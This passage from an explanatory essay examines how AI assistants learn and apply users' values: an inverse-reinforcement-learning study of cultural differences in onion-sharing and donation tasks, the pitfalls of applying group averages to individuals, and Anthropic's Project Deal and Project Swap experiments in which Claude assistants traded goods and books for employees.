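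The researchers trained a reward function for each group on recordings from the first round, using a version of maximum-entropy IRL. Each of the 2,958 recordings runs from picking up an onion to putting it down, and 16 percent end with the player sharing it. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's. These weights differ by a factor of more than three, while the amount of sharing differed by less than two, so the weights don't directly measure how much more generous one group is.

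Oliveira and colleagues then applied the reward functions to six new kitchens, some of which made helping easier and some harder. In every kitchen, the Latino group's function still assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the White group's did. No people played in these kitchens, so the result doesn't show whether either function predicts how much people would share.

The last test used money instead of onions. An assistant started with 5 units and another player with 2. Both had regular expenses, but the assistant received larger payments. At each of 100 steps, the assistant could keep its money or donate one unit, and it incurred a penalty if it ran out. The assistant with the Latino group's values donated more often.

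That result follows almost directly from how the researchers set up the task. They decided by hand that "other agent has onion" in the kitchen corresponds to "other agent has the resource" in the donation task, and that "onions in pot" corresponds to "I have the resource". They then copied over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The hard part of such a transfer is recognizing which features correspond, and the researchers did that for the assistant. The Social Contract AI assistant, which had to infer whether medicine was like dollars, became much more generous when the good changed.

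The correct match is not obvious here either. The kitchen features also included "agent has onion", which sounds closer to having the resource than an onion in a pot. People might also treat money differently from onions. Oliveira and colleagues recommend having both groups play the donation game to check the predictions. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

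Participants' willingness to share also changed during the experiment. In the second round they moved to the harder kitchen, where half of them worked with a program that gave them onions and half with one that never did. In the third round they returned to the easier kitchen, and those who had received help shared roughly twice as much as they had in the first round, while the others shared about the same amount. Both groups had experienced the longer walk in the harder kitchen, so that experience does not explain the increase.

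A fixed weight on the other player's success can't describe this behavior. Participants may have wanted to return a favor, or they may have learned from the helpful program that sharing was normal in this game. The reward functions can't represent either explanation because they were learned only from the first round and have no feature for having received help. An assistant using them would underestimate how much these people shared after being helped.

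### Applying a group average to one person

In a University of Washington news release, the senior author, Rajesh Rao, suggests that a company could train a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. But group membership explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how much participants shared in the first round, so an assistant could infer very little about a user's generosity from group membership alone.

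The difference between the groups also partly reflects gender. Men shared more than women, and that gap was about twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Men made up 48 percent of the Latino participants but only 22 percent of the White participants. The cultural difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, but they trained the reward functions on the unadjusted recordings, so the assistants probably learned some of the gender difference as if it were cultural.

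A group average is more useful as a prior that the assistant updates with the user's own choices. Suppose generous players share half of their onions and other players share 5 percent. Suppose also that 30 percent of one group and 15 percent of another are generous. If a player shares two of their first three onions, the probability that they are generous rises to 96 percent in the first group and 90 percent in the second, so the player's group makes little difference after three observations.

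Participants also gave up very little by sharing in this game. Oliveira and colleagues paid them $2 regardless of how many soups they delivered, so sharing an onion reduced their points but not their pay. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if sharing required a larger sacrifice.

### Assistants that trade for their users

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested assistants in trades with real goods and money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their assistant to bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The assistants then advertised items, haggled and agreed on prices without consulting their users. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

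The assistants in this market all used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging anything. In two of these runs, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an assistant that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
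| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, compared with 4.06 |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. In one case, an Opus assistant sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku assistant sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage. Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs without saying which model they had in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. This is consistent with chance, but with so few people, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be from about 41 to 78 percent. The price advantage also comes to less than $15 per person over about five deals, which may matter less to someone than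 whether they got the bike they wanted.

Telling an assistant to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Sellers who gave this instruction did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews.

One assistant bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had inferred his taste very accurately, but not the fact that he had no use for a second board. An assistant with a record of past purchases could make the same mistake if it treated every purchase as evidence that the user wanted another.

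The prices and ratings depend on both how well each assistant understood its user and how well it bargained. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured understanding separately. Employees in six offices chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read, then sent assistants to trade books for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the assistants' rankings agreed with their users' on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

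Anthropic found that the assistants traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the assistants had too little information about their users. Asking each employee to choose between a few pairs of books might have supplied some of the missing information, since Ellis and Huang's assistant learned as much from a subject's two choices between lotteries as from the subject's written instructions.
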